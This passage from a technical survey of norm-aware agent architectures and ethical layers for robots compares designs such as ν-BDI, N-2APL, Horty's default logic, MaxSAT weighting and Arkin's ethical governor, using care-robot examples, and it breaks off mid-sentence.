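This method is weak because a norm can refer only to one specific instance of a plan or to all of its instances. Suppose the robot has a single delivery plan, "take medicine m to resident r along corridor c". The manager can forbid one exact delivery or all deliveries. To ban only the east corridor in a home with 20 medicines and 40 residents, the manager would need 800 prohibitions. Meneguzzi and colleagues, reviewing this earlier work, call this coarseness a serious obstacle to wide use.

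There is also no proof that the method works in general. Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2013) point out in *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* that Meneguzzi and Luck did not define a formal semantics for the method, so they could not prove how far their agents comply.

### Narrowing a plan's variables

ν-BDI, a later architecture by Meneguzzi and colleagues, attaches a range of values to each norm, so a single prohibition can cover corridors 3 to 5 for every medicine and resident. The delivery plan stays in the library, and the robot can still use it with corridor 1 or 2. A prohibition applies to every value in its range, but an obligation requires only one, so a robot obliged to inspect a corridor in the range 3 to 5 can comply by inspecting corridor 4.

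Their worked example is a flood. Area 1 contains high-risk buildings, and areas 2 to 5 do not. When the water in area 1 reaches a medium level, the agent has a plan with three steps: isolate area 1, evacuate its people to another area, and send in an emergency crew from a third area with a higher number than the second. Two norms apply:

- It is forbidden to evacuate people into an unsafe area.
- It is obligatory to send the crew from nearby, which for area 1 means from areas 2 to 4.

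The plan can be carried out in six ways. The agent scores each way as the number of norms it fulfils minus the number it violates.

| People go to | Crew comes from | Prohibition | Obligation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Respected | Fulfilled | 2 |
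| Area 3 | Area 5 | Respected | Violated | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Respected | Violated | 0 |

Nothing forbids using area 2 when the flood alert arrives. But isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, so the prohibition on using area 2 takes effect between the first step and the second. The agent detects this because it simulates each option to the end before choosing. The simulation assumes that every action succeeds.

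The scoring is cruder than the rest of the design. If the crew in area 4 were busy, the three best remaining options would tie at 0, even though one would send people into an unsafe area and the only problem with the other two is that the crew would come from too far away.

The full formula also includes the value of the goal itself:

utility = base utility + (norms fulfilled × reward) − (norms violated × penalty)

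A sufficiently valuable goal can therefore justify a violation. Meneguzzi and colleagues give the example of rescue vehicles that break traffic norms to reach a critically ill survivor. A designer who wants strict compliance can set the base utility and the reward to zero. Any option with a violation then scores below zero, and the agent can discard it as soon as the simulation reaches the violation. Alternatively, the designer can cap the number of violations an option may contain.

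Meneguzzi and colleagues tested ν-BDI on a hypothetical evacuation and claim that reasoning about norms keeps computing time "within reasonable bounds". The claim doesn't cover the quality of the agent's choices, which depends on the weights.

### Accepting a sanction

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, attach a sanction to every norm, and they call an agent *norm-aware* if it can consider its goals, norms and sanctions before choosing a plan. Their programming language, N-2APL, still treats obligations and prohibitions differently. It adds each obligation, with its deadline, to the agent's list of goals. It stores prohibitions separately, and the agent checks its plans against them.

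Each norm's priority depends on how important it is for the agent to avoid the sanction. For example, a researcher who has agreed to review conference papers goes on a blacklist if the reviews are late, but may accept this if a family emergency comes up. An agent incurs the sanction for a missed obligation once, but incurs the sanction for a prohibition with each violation, so an author who submits three papers over the page limit can have all three rejected.

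The agent then has to fit its plans into the available time. Some plans need its undivided attention, like reviewing a paper, while others can run in parallel, like eating a sandwich on a train. The program contains a fixed duration for every plan. The scheduler considers the plans in order of priority, starting with the highest, and keeps a plan if it passes two tests:

- The agent can finish it by its deadline without making any plan it has already kept late.
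- It does not violate a prohibition with a higher priority than its own.

In an invented schedule, the care robot has four plans at 19:40 and can carry out only one at a time. A prohibition with priority 3 bars it from the kitchen while the cooks are working.

| Plan | Source | Priority | Minutes needed | Deadline | Enters the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver medicine | Obligation | 5 | 10 | 20:00 | Yes |
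| Recharge | Goal | 4 | 15 | 20:10 | No |
| Put the lounge chairs away | Obligation | 2 | 10 | 20:05 | No |
| Fetch a newspaper | Goal | 1 | 5 | 20:30 | Yes |

1. *Medicine.* The route goes through the kitchen, but 5 is higher than 3, so the scheduler keeps the plan. The robot will deliver the medicine from 19:40 to 19:50 and accept the sanction for entering the kitchen.
2. *Recharging.* This fits from 19:50 to 20:05.
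3. *Chairs.* Their deadline is earlier than the one for recharging, so the scheduler tries to put them second, from 19:50 to 20:00. Recharging would then finish at 20:15, five minutes late. The scheduler drops the chairs, and the robot accepts a second sanction.
4. *Newspaper.* The robot has time for this from 20:05 to 20:10, but the plan violates a prohibition with a higher priority. The scheduler drops it.

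The robot ends up with two plans and two sanctions. It has ranked one of its own goals above an obligation. Meneguzzi and Luck's agent could do this only by ignoring the obligation from the start.

Suppose a detour around the kitchen would take 13 minutes. The robot could deliver the medicine by 19:53, finish recharging by 20:08 and avoid one of the sanctions. But a plan's priority comes from the goal it serves, so both routes have priority 5 and the scheduler does not favour the detour. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists N-2APL among the systems that do not use norms to choose between plans for the same goal.

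If the cooks leave at 20:15, the robot could fetch the newspaper then and still meet the 20:30 deadline. N-2APL cannot represent this because its prohibitions have no end time. Alechina and colleagues left out end times after proving that including them would make the scheduling problem intractable, meaning that the computing time could become impractical as the number of plans grows. Without end times, the computing time grows at most with the square of the number of plans.

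N-2APL also accepts schedules that are not the best possible, again to keep the problem tractable. Suppose three plans have equal priority, and the robot has time either for the first alone or for both the second and the third. Either choice is rational in N-2APL, so the robot may fulfil one obligation when it could have fulfilled two. As with priorities in BOID, no number of minor sanctions can outweigh a major one.

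Alechina and colleagues say in a footnote that their agent is motivated to avoid sanctions, not to achieve obligations. As in the model that ranks worlds by punishment, an unenforced obligation would therefore have no effect on the agent's choices unless the designer invented a sanction for it.

### Whether a norm should be a filter

A *filter* removes forbidden options before the agent compares the rest. Dignum, Morley and colleagues, in *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents* (2000), argue against using norms this way because the agent would then obey every norm whenever it could. They want obedience to be a decision the agent makes for a reason. In their example, an academic department has a norm of attending the weekly seminar, and one week a member of staff is also obliged to make a telephone call at the same time. A filter that enforced attendance would remove the call from the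 options, however important it was.

They propose *deontic events* instead. When the condition of a norm or obligation becomes true, the program puts an event in the same queue as the agent's other events, and the agent looks for a plan that responds to it. The obvious plan is to comply, but an unscrupulous agent might respond to a burdensome obligation by planning to leave the country.

The objection applies to plan suppression, although Meneguzzi and Luck's agent does make a choice, since it can ignore a norm when it first receives it. But according to Winikoff and colleagues, it cannot later decide to violate a norm. The agent therefore has to choose before it knows the consequences of complying. The ban on the wet corridor may seem reasonable at nine o'clock, but not ten minutes later, when a resident collapses at the far end.

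A designer may want a robot to always obey some prohibitions, though, such as "never give a resident a drug that nobody has prescribed for her". If the robot can weigh this rule against its goals, a goal may outweigh it because of a false belief or a badly chosen number. The same reasoning supports giving robots an ethical layer that vetoes actions.

A designer can get the same result from N-2APL by giving the drug rule the highest priority, so that the scheduler drops every plan that violates it. However, this protection ends if someone adds a goal with a higher priority, whereas a separate filter does not depend on the agent's other priorities.

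The reply is convincing for a short list of prohibitions on actions, which a robot can obey all at once, but less so for obligations, which can compete for the robot's time. A care robot could therefore use a filter for the drug rule and weigh everything else. Any rule in the filter also needs its exceptions written in, as the bedroom rule needs one for calls for help.

### Obligations reduced to permissions

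In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) treat all norms, including obligations, as "guard rails, rather than motivators". Their agent selects a plan for reasons other than the norms, then checks whether the plan is permissible and carries it out only if it is.

Their example is a user called Karli who keeps revising her wishes. She first says, "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she says that the agent may tell her husband about her prescriptions. Later she has children, and says that it must tell them about her health conditions. For sensitive information like this, the agent uses a closed default, so it may share only what Karli has allowed. It combines her statements as follows:

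- A later permission creates an exception to an earlier prohibition if it covers the same ground or less.
- A later prohibition cancels an earlier permission if it covers the same ground or more.
- If a prohibition is narrower than a permission, or the two only partly overlap, the prohibition wins wherever both apply, whichever came first.

If Karli now repeated her first statement, both exceptions would disappear. The agent would not need to edit or delete her earlier statements, because it works out what is permissible each time it considers a plan.

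Permissions have a larger role here than in most of the other designs. ν-BDI handles only obligations and prohibitions, N-2APL also lacks permissions, and Winikoff and colleagues leave out "may" norms because these do not constrain behaviour. Leaving permissions out is reasonable if the agent may do anything not forbidden. Olson and colleagues say Kollingbaum and Norman's approach implicitly assumes this. Under a closed default, where anything not permitted is forbidden, an agent without permissions could do nothing.

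Olson and colleagues tested their rules with SocialBot, a dialogue program that answers questions about its users' likes and dislikes. They wrote 1,536 artificial dialogues to cover the possible kinds of conflict. In one, a user, Plato, likes juice and soda. He forbids SocialBot to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then says that it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot should decline to answer, because the two statements only partly overlap and the prohibition takes precedence.

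SocialBot gave the correct response in every dialogue, which is good evidence that the program follows its rules. It is weaker evidence about real conversations, and Olson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of action on artificial data. Every dialogue ends with a question, so the test could not show what SocialBot does about an obligation when nobody asks.

By design, the program treats an obligation only as a permission, so it does not act on the obligation unprompted. Karli's statement that the agent must tell her children about her health only makes it permissible for the agent to answer if they ask. If they never ask, they will never learn of a condition that they may have inherited. In the notation of deontic logic, the program discards O p (p is obligatory) and keeps only P p (p is permitted), which follows from it. The program therefore cannot register silence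 as a violation.

### When an obligation cannot start a plan

A programmer could make a care robot built this way report falls by adding reporting to its goals, and the filter would let the report through. But the duty would now exist in two places. If the care home later required the robot to report falls to a doctor instead of a nurse, the filter would allow reports to the doctor, but the goal would still produce reports to the nurse. The robot would no longer adapt to changing norms, which was the purpose of the design.

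The loss can also stop a robot from doing its ordinary work. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe a search-and-rescue robot that surveys a building room by room. It joins a team with the norm that a robot must tell the others it has surveyed a room before going to another. Its own plans don't include sending these messages. A filter would block it from leaving the first room, and nothing would make it send the message, so it would stay there.

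Van Riemsdijk and colleagues considered giving the robot the goal of informing the others, but it might then send the message too late. With a new rule, "if you have surveyed a room, tell the others", the robot might follow its existing rule for moving on instead. Their solution adds a mechanism on top of the robot's normal decision-making that stops it from leaving and triggers the message.

Winikoff and colleagues get a similar effect without modifying the agent's programming platform. They turn each norm into a goal with two plans, one that violates the norm and one that conforms to it. In their example, an agent travelling to work must have a ticket if it uses public transport, or else pay a fine. The designer links the public transport plan to the ticket norm. When the agent reaches that link, it can conform by buying a ticket or violate the norm by doing nothing. If the norm instead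 prohibits an action, such as making a phone call on the train, the agent conforms by doing nothing and violates the norm by making the call.

This lets an obligation add a step to a plan, which Winikoff and colleagues say ν-BDI cannot do. In ν-BDI, the obligation to send a nearby crew favours some ways of carrying out the flood plan, but the flood alert triggers the plan. The ticket norm likewise takes effect only because the agent is already on its way to work. Someone may fall while the care robot is parked and has no plan to which a designer could link the duty to report the fall. Dignum and colleagues propose deontic events, which cover this case because the fall makes the obligation apply, and the resulting event can start a plan even if the robot was doing nothing.

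## Conflicts and priorities

A fall can start a plan even in a parked robot, but two falls at once start two plans, and the robot may be able to carry out only one. Conflicts like this differ in what collides:

- *Obligation against obligation.* Two residents fall at opposite ends of the building, and the robot must stay with each of them until a nurse comes.
- *Obligation against prohibition.* Medicine is due in a bedroom whose door is closed.
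- *Obligation against goal.* A resident falls while the robot is on its way to the charger.
- *Prohibition against goal.* The shortest route to the charger goes through the kitchen, where the robot must not go while the cooks are working.

Giving up a goal wrongs nobody, so a robot can usually resolve a conflict with a goal by making a new plan. The exception is a goal that an obligation depends on. If someone falls when the robot must charge immediately or run out of power before its medicine round, the conflict is between two obligations, responding to the fall and delivering the medicine.

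Some conflicts lie in the rules themselves. If one regulation requires a fire door to be open at night and another requires it to be shut, nobody can comply with both, however much time, staff or battery they have, so someone has to amend or rank the regulations. In the case of the two falls, by contrast, the rules are compatible and a second robot would remove the conflict. The case of the closed bedroom is in between. Its rules are compatible while the door is open, but once the door is closed a second robot would not help, because the ban applies to that robot too.

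*Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, by Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues, gives a test for conflicts between norms on a single action. The norms conflict if no values for the action's variables satisfy all of them and no permission excuses the violation. Suppose a care-home robot must deliver a medicine between 19:45 and 20:00, but a quiet period bans deliveries from 19:30 to 20:30. No delivery time satisfies both norms, so they conflict unless the home permits medicine deliveries during the quiet period. The test would miss a conflict between obligations to respond to two residents' falls, because the responses are different actions.

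### Why standard deontic logic cannot represent a dilemma

Under axiom D of SDL, an obligation to enter the bedroom, O e, contradicts a ban on entering it, O ¬e. A program that contained both could derive any obligation, such as one to empty the medicine cabinet onto the floor. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) accepts this result for unresolvable conflicts, but lets a more specific obligation override a more general one.

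Dropping axiom D is not enough, because the rest of SDL still makes everything obligatory:

1. For any q, "if e, then if not-e, then q" is a logical truth, so SDL makes it obligatory.
2. By axiom K, this and O e give O(¬e → q).
3. By K again, this and O ¬e give O q.

A logic that can represent dilemmas has to block the inference from two separate obligations to an obligation to do both. Brian Chellas's *minimal deontic logic* does so by evaluating each obligation separately. The drawback is that a robot that ought to bring a resident her medicine and ought to bring her water cannot infer that it ought to bring both.

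SDL has a different problem with the two falls. The obligations to be with each resident are consistent in SDL as long as the robot is with both residents in some ideal world. If the robot can't actually reach both, SDL implies that it will violate an obligation but doesn't determine which one it should meet. If the designer instead makes it impossible in every world to be with both residents, the obligations contradict each other again.

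### One case and three ways to rank

In a hypothetical case, the care robot is obliged to give a resident her medicine and to take her temperature for the doctor. It can do both only inside a closed bedroom, which it is prohibited from entering. Nobody has called for help and no nurse is free. The penalty is 5 for violating each obligation and 8 for violating the prohibition. The table compares three methods and includes a variant in which the medicine is vital and the penalty for missing it is 50.

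| Method | Medicine 5, temperature 5 | Medicine 50, temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Put prohibitions first | Stay out | Stay out |
| Avoid the gravest single violation | Stay out (8 is worse than 5) | Enter (50 is worse than 8) |
| Minimise the total cost | Enter (8 against 10) | Enter (8 against 55) |

If prohibitions always come first, the designer never has to weigh an obligation against a prohibition. This resembles Foot's view that negative duties are generally stricter than positive ones, but it allows no exceptions, so a resident may go without insulin because of a rule about a closed door. The method also depends on how duties are worded. If the care home rewrites "give the resident her medicine by 20:00" as "do not let 20:00 pass without giving the resident her medicine", both options break a prohibition, and the method cannot choose between them.

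To avoid the most serious violation, a robot only needs violations ranked by seriousness. The designer has to judge that intruding is worse than missing a medicine, but not how much worse. As in BOID and N-2APL, no number of lesser violations can outweigh a more serious one, which is hard to accept if forty residents miss their medicine to protect one resident's privacy.

Adding penalties assumes that all wrongs can be measured on a common scale and summed. The sum may count the same harm twice. If the doctor wants the temperature only to check how the medicine is working, missing both tasks may be little worse than missing the medicine alone. Addition also lets trivial wrongs outweigh serious ones. If leaving a lounge chair out of place carries a penalty of 1, nine chairs are enough to justify entering the bedroom to move them.

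A designer can make adding penalties give the same result as a strict ranking by setting the prohibition's penalty to 11, more than the penalties for both obligations combined. But someone has to recalculate this number whenever the care home adds an obligation.

The numbers could come from fines or other penalties, but these measure the consequences for the violator, which may differ from the harm to the resident. The designer could also ask the staff which violations they would accept. If they would not enter for one task costing 5 but would enter for two such tasks, any cost of entering between 5 and 10 fits their answers. The figure of 8 is then partly arbitrary, but this matters only in cases that depend on the exact figure, such as two tasks with a total cost of 9.

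Oren and colleagues tested norm weighing with a simulated agent that clears bombs from a grid, using values they chose themselves. The agent gains 10 for exploding a very dangerous bomb, loses 100 for exploding one too close to itself, and loses 1 for stepping onto a square with a dangerous bomb. When dangerous bombs surround it, an agent that must comply with every norm never moves, while the weighing agent steps onto one of the bombs and explodes the one on the opposite side from two squares away.

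This situation was rare, so weighing improved results only slightly in randomly generated grids. Both agents took about 13 seconds to choose each action. The escape also depends on the low penalty for stepping onto a bomb. If the penalty had been 11, the loss would have been greater than the gain from the explosion.

### Reasons as default rules

The philosopher John Horty developed a theory of priorities in which reasons are *default rules*, rules that hold unless something defeats them. A *default theory* contains a set of facts, a set of default rules of the form "if X, then Y", and a priority order on the rules. For the bedroom, the facts are that medicine is due, a temperature reading is due and the door is closed. There are three rules:

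- *Medicine:* if medicine is due in a bedroom, enter.
- *Temperature:* if a reading is due in a bedroom, enter.
- *Door:* if the door is closed, stay out.

Suppose the door rule has priority over the other two. Joris Graff sets out Horty's definitions in a chapter of *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023). They apply to the bedroom as follows:

1. *Choose a scenario.* A scenario is any set of rules that the robot might accept. Take the one that contains only the door rule.
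2. *Find the triggered rules.* A rule is triggered if its condition follows from the facts and the conclusions of the scenario. All three rules are triggered.
3. *Find the conflicted rules.* A rule is conflicted if the facts and the scenario's conclusions imply the opposite of its own conclusion. The medicine and temperature rules are conflicted, because the scenario already includes staying out.
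4. *Find the defeated rules.* A triggered rule defeats another if it has higher priority and an incompatible conclusion. The door rule defeats the other two.
5. *Check the scenario.* A scenario is *proper* if it contains every triggered rule that is neither conflicted nor defeated, and no other rules. This one passes, and no other scenario does.
6. *Draw the conclusions.* Everything that follows from the facts and the conclusions of a proper scenario forms an *extension*. Here it includes staying out.

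Without the priorities there are two proper scenarios, one containing the door rule and the other containing the medicine and temperature rules. Horty gives two ways to derive obligations in such cases. On the *conflict account*, the robot ought to do whatever is in at least one extension, so it ought to enter and ought to stay out. This is a real dilemma, but it does not make everything obligatory, because the two obligations come from separate extensions. On the *disjunctive account*, an obligation must hold in every extension, so all that follows is the useless "enter or stay out". *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), which applies Horty's theory to artificial agents, appears to swap these two conditions.

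The priorities can also depend on circumstances. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) distinguishes theories with a fixed priority order from those with a variable order determined by reasons. For example, one rule could put the door above an ordinary medicine, and another could put insulin above the door. A rule can also *disable* another, so that the other is no longer triggered. For example, a further rule could disable the door rule if a resident calls for help.

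Horty's theory gives the same answer as the method of avoiding the gravest violation, because the door rule defeats each of the other rules separately. A designer could add a rule for the combination, "if medicine and a reading are both due, enter", and rank it above the door rule. Graff objects that this quickly becomes unwieldy, since each combination of reasons may need its own rule. Ten obligations have 1,013 combinations of two or more.

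Graff therefore gives the rules numerical strengths. The strengths of the reasons on each side add up, and considerations that strengthen or weaken a reason multiply its strength. In the bedroom example, the reasons for entering total 10 and the reason against, which comes from the door, is 8, so the robot enters. If the medicine is only a vitamin tablet, the designer might halve the strength of that reason. The total for entering then falls to 7.5, and the robot stays out. A call for help multiplies the 8 by zero, which removes the reason against entering.

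Graff interprets the result as an action's degree of rightness, and none of these numbers are probabilities. He suggests that a program might learn the strengths from people's judgements. The usual training method adjusts numbers gradually, but some of Graff's functions switch abruptly between 0 and 1, so he calls such training an "uncertain aspiration". The system also excludes loops, which makes it hard to represent two actions that each rule out the other.

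Other recent work builds on the default logic that Raymond Reiter published in 1980. Each of Reiter's rules includes an explicit consistency test, and the rule's conclusion follows if its condition holds and nothing known contradicts the test. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) uses such rules to resolve conflicts. It notes that applying them in different orders can produce contradictory extensions (sets of conclusions), which some systems avoid by fixing the order.

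In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) attach to each step of a proof a record of what must and must not follow from its premises. This lets them represent Plato's example of a duty to return a borrowed weapon unless its owner has gone mad. Their reasoner is *credulous*: it accepts a conclusion found in at least one extension. They argue that a sceptical reasoner would discard viable obligations too early. This is a good reason to consider both of two conflicting obligations, but a robot still needs a way to choose between them.

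### The least violation, given what the robot believes

Rankings are less useful if the robot does not know which norms apply. Engesser and Ciabattoni's *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) combines weighted norms with a logic of belief, or *doxastic* logic. Their agent chooses the decision with the lowest total weight of violated norms.

In one deontic logic, obligations and prohibitions apply only to simple statements, such as "the robot enters", not to compounds such as "the robot enters or waits". The statements F p ("p is forbidden") and O ¬p ("not-p is obligatory") are separate, so the same act can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. The restriction to simple statements also blocks Ross's paradox, in which an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it.

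The main example is an autonomous car with an emergency vehicle behind it. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move to the right for an emergency vehicle. Another, with weight 2, prohibits this if a cyclist is there. The car has information about the emergency vehicle but not about whether there is a cyclist.

| | No cyclist | Cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
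| Stay in position | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The *objectively* best decision depends on the facts, while the *subjectively* best decision depends on what the car believes. If there is no cyclist, moving right is objectively best. For the subjectively best decision, Engesser and Ciabattoni assume the worst case that the car's beliefs allow, so the car should stay in position whether or not a cyclist is there.

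This caution does not depend on probabilities. The car would stay even if the chance of a cyclist were one in a thousand, when moving would have an expected penalty of 0.002, against 1 for staying. Engesser and Ciabattoni reply that averaging would be unjustified because the possibilities need not be equally likely. That is a good argument against weighting them equally, but a car with a reliable detector may have an estimate of their probabilities it could use instead.

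They prove that the subjective and objective answers coincide under three conditions:

- *Decision-soundness.* The agent has at least one possible decision, and all its possible decisions are consistent with the facts, norms and beliefs in the problem.
- *Locality.* The conditions of norms refer only to the agent's own beliefs. The agent also has a definite belief about every norm, and about whatever the norm requires or forbids, unless these are its own to decide.
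- *Truthfulness.* None of the agent's beliefs about matters outside its control is false, although it may lack beliefs about some of them.

To make the car's norms local, the paper rewrites the prohibition as "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist", and requires the car to move only when it has ruled one out. Staying in position is then the best decision on both measures, even if the road is clear, so the emergency vehicle still has to wait. The car can follow the rewritten norms with the information it has, but they do not improve that information.

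For local, decision-sound problems, a program can translate the choice into *weighted partial MaxSAT*. In an ordinary satisfiability (SAT) problem, a program looks for a way to make each of several statements true or false so that a list of requirements all hold. In weighted partial MaxSAT, some requirements are *hard* and must hold, while the rest are *soft* and carry a penalty if they fail. The program looks for the assignment with the lowest total penalty. In the bedroom case:

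- *Hard requirements:* the robot can give the medicine only if it enters, and can take the temperature only if it enters.
- *Soft requirements:* it gives the medicine (5), takes the temperature (5) and does not enter (8).

Entering and doing both tasks carries a penalty of 8, staying out carries 10, and entering to do only one task carries 13. The solver therefore selects entering and doing both. Translation time grows polynomially with problem size, but solving the translated problem can still take very long in the worst case. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation or tested it on large rulebooks.

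### Chisholm's puzzle

A robot also needs norms for what to do after it has violated another norm. In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that SDL handles these *contrary-to-duty obligations* badly. His example is about a man called Jones:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
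4. He does not go.

The four statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. But under axiom K, the first two imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming. The other two imply that he ought not to, and axiom D makes this a contradiction.

For the care robot, let m be "the robot gives the medicine" and r be "the robot records the dose as given":

1. O m: the robot ought to give the medicine.
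2. O(m → r): it ought to be that if it gives the medicine, it records the dose.
3. ¬m → O ¬r: if it does not give the medicine, it ought not to record the dose.
4. ¬m: it does not give the medicine.

In every ideal world the robot gives the medicine and records it, so O r (the robot ought to record the dose) is true. But if the robot missed the delivery and still acted on O r, it would record a dose the resident never had, and a nurse relying on the record would not give her the medicine later.

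Rewriting the second statement as m → O r removes the contradiction. But in classical logic a conditional is true whenever its condition is false, so the rewritten statement follows if the robot did not give the medicine. A care home's rule should not follow from a robot's failure to act. Engesser and Ciabattoni avoid this by making conditional norms a separate kind of statement, which the designer enters explicitly.

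Another approach is to assign the obligations to different times, so that the duty to deliver applies before 20:00 and the duty not to record a dose applies afterwards. However, Gupta and colleagues discuss a version of the puzzle in which timing does not help, because all four statements can apply to the same moment: there ought to be no dog; if there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign; if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign; and there is a dog.

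### Why a priority order is not enough

A priority order determines which of two conflicting norms a robot should follow. Suppose a robot must give a patient medicine and must not falsify the record. These duties do not conflict, because the robot can comply with both by giving the medicine. If it misses the delivery, the priority order does not create a duty to tell a nurse. The designer has to add a rule that takes effect when the first duty is violated, such as "if the medicine is late, tell a nurse within five minutes".

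A rule can create a new norm even when nobody has violated anything. In an example from Oren and colleagues, an obligation to build a refugee camp brings an obligation to build roads. They present this as a way to model contrary-to-duty obligations, but those apply only when another obligation has been violated.

After a robot violates an obligation, its program must also continue to represent the required act as something the robot should have done. In Horty's theory, once "the medicine was not given" is among the facts, a rule requiring the robot to give it is conflicted, so no extension contains the rule's conclusion. A rule for missed doses can still apply, but the extension does not show that the robot should have given the medicine.

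Gupta and colleagues let a program drop an obligation once it can prove that the agent has violated it. They use the same method for an exception, in which people should not eat with their fingers but must do so if served asparagus. The program should record the two cases differently, because Jones violated an obligation by letting his neighbours down, while the diner did nothing wrong. Elsewhere, they name each failure. If a borrower wrecks a friend's car, the program derives "fail to return car", which other rules can then use.

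If norms are weighted, the violation still counts toward the total penalty. Suppose missing the medicine carries a penalty of 5 and falsifying the record a penalty of 3. Missing the medicine but keeping an honest record gives a total of 5, while doing both gives 8. Engesser and Ciabattoni point out that violating both norms is always worse than violating only the first, as long as the weights are positive. They add that when several norms interact, the designer still has to choose the weights carefully.

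### What remains of an overridden obligation

Suppose the robot enters the closed bedroom because that action has the lowest total cost, and it wakes the resident. If she had called for help, the prohibition on entering would not have applied, and she would have no complaint. But she did not call, so the prohibition applied and was outweighed, and it is less clear whether she is owed anything.

W. D. Ross, whose theory of overridable duties Graff takes as a model, argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to relieve another person's distress should still make it up to the person they made the promise to. Bernard Williams made a related point in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), arguing that an "ought" we do not act on may survive the decision and be a reason for regret.

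The opposing view is that only the winning duty was ever a real obligation. On this view, the robot did nothing wrong by entering, so an apology would admit a wrong that never happened. This is a reasonable objection to apologizing, but a weaker objection to repairing the effects of an unmet duty. If the robot had stayed out, the resident would still have needed her medicine, whether or not staying out was right. The robot can also explain its choice without admitting guilt. If an apology is due, it may mean more from the care home, which chose the weights for the duties, than from a machine that may be incapable of regret.

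An architecture can record what remains if it keeps overridden norms separate from those that never applied. Horty's definitions provide the distinction, because a defeated rule is still triggered and a disabled one is not. The MaxSAT translation has a separate variable for each norm that is true when the agent violates it, so its solution already includes a list of violations. For the bedroom, the robot could store the following:

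| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Norm | Do not enter a closed bedroom |
| Owed to | The resident |
| Status | Overridden at 19:56 |
| Reason | Medicine and temperature (10 against 8) |
| Repair | Explain the entry to the resident and report it to a nurse by 20:30 |
| Repair completed | No |

The repair has to be an obligation with its own deadline. Otherwise, the entry is only a log that nothing in the program will act on.

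The designer must also decide whether a violation should carry a smaller penalty when the robot expects to repair it afterward. If promising an explanation reduced the penalty for entering from 8 to 4, the robot would enter to avoid a penalty of 5 for missing a single task, which the original weights ruled out. Keeping the full penalty prevents the robot from using explanations to justify entering bedrooms more often. If the records still show it entering the same room every evening, the staff could schedule the medicine round earlier, before the resident closes her door.

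## Ethical layers in robots

A ranking of norms affects what a robot does only if some part of the robot applies it. Roboticists often give this job to an *ethical layer*, which is separate from the ordinary controller and checks the robot's actions on ethical grounds. Some layers can only allow or veto actions that the controller proposes. Such a layer can keep a care robot out of a closed bedroom, but it can't make a parked robot report a fall. Other layers can also start actions that the controller never proposed.

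### Hospital robots and machine proof

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) sets two conditions for a robot that works under a human-chosen code of ethics. The robot must take only permissible actions, and it must perform every obligatory action except where actions tie or conflict. A veto on impermissible actions could meet the first condition but not the second, which requires the robot to act. Bringsjord and colleagues wanted machine-checked proofs that a robot meets both conditions, because a robot that has behaved well in every test may still misbehave later.

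Their example is the original of the hospital case that Furbach and colleagues translated into SDL. In the original, robot R1 could end one patient's life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists, and robot R2 could delay another patient's expensive painkiller to save money. As before, the best outcome requires both robots to refrain. Four codes are available:

| Code | R1's obligation | R2's obligation | Can the prover derive the best outcome? |
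|---|---|---|---|
| J | End life support | None | No |
| J* | End life support | Delay the painkiller | No |
| O | None | Do not delay the painkiller | No |
| O* | Do not end life support | Do not delay the painkiller | Yes |

Bringsjord and colleagues show which robot is responsible by using a logic with one operator for "this agent sees to it that p" and another for "this agent ought to see to it that p". To get from what the robots ought to do to what they actually do, they assume that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that p, then it does see to it that p. They call such obligations *stringent*.

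The proof shows that the best outcome follows if O* is in force and the robots meet their stringent obligations, but not that any particular robot's software meets them. Bringsjord and colleagues also conclude that the best outcome is obtainable only under O*. This is too strong, because under O, R1 might still leave the life support on without being obliged to.

R1 can comply with O* by standing still, but R2 has to bring the painkiller. When the code gives no verdict, Bringsjord and colleagues would have the robots suspend their behaviour while people work out the answer. This is cautious for R1, but it leaves R2's patient in pain. Bringsjord and colleagues also acknowledge that their two conditions don't cover situations in which someone has already violated an obligation, as in Chisholm's puzzle.

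### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009, Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech developed a prototype of his *ethical governor*, which checks a military robot's proposed actions one at a time. The governor sits between the robot's controller and its actuators, and is named after the device that kept steam engines running within safe limits. The prototype controlled a simulated unmanned aircraft.

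The governor stores each rule as a *constraint* with a type, an origin, a logical condition and a marker that shows whether the rule is active. The forbidding constraints form the set C_F and come from the laws of war or from a mission's rules of engagement. The obligating constraints form the set C_O and come from the rules of engagement. The constraint that protects cultural property, for example, has the condition "the robot has identified the target, and the target is near a cultural landmark". When the controller proposes to fire, the governor takes four steps:

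1. It checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. It evaluates C_F. If the condition of any active constraint is true, it blocks the attack.
3. It evaluates C_O. If no active constraint has a true condition, it blocks the attack.
4. It searches for the weapon and release position that would do the least collateral damage, and blocks the attack if even this damage is too great for the target's military importance.

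Steps 2 and 3 amount to a short formula, in which ∧ means "and":

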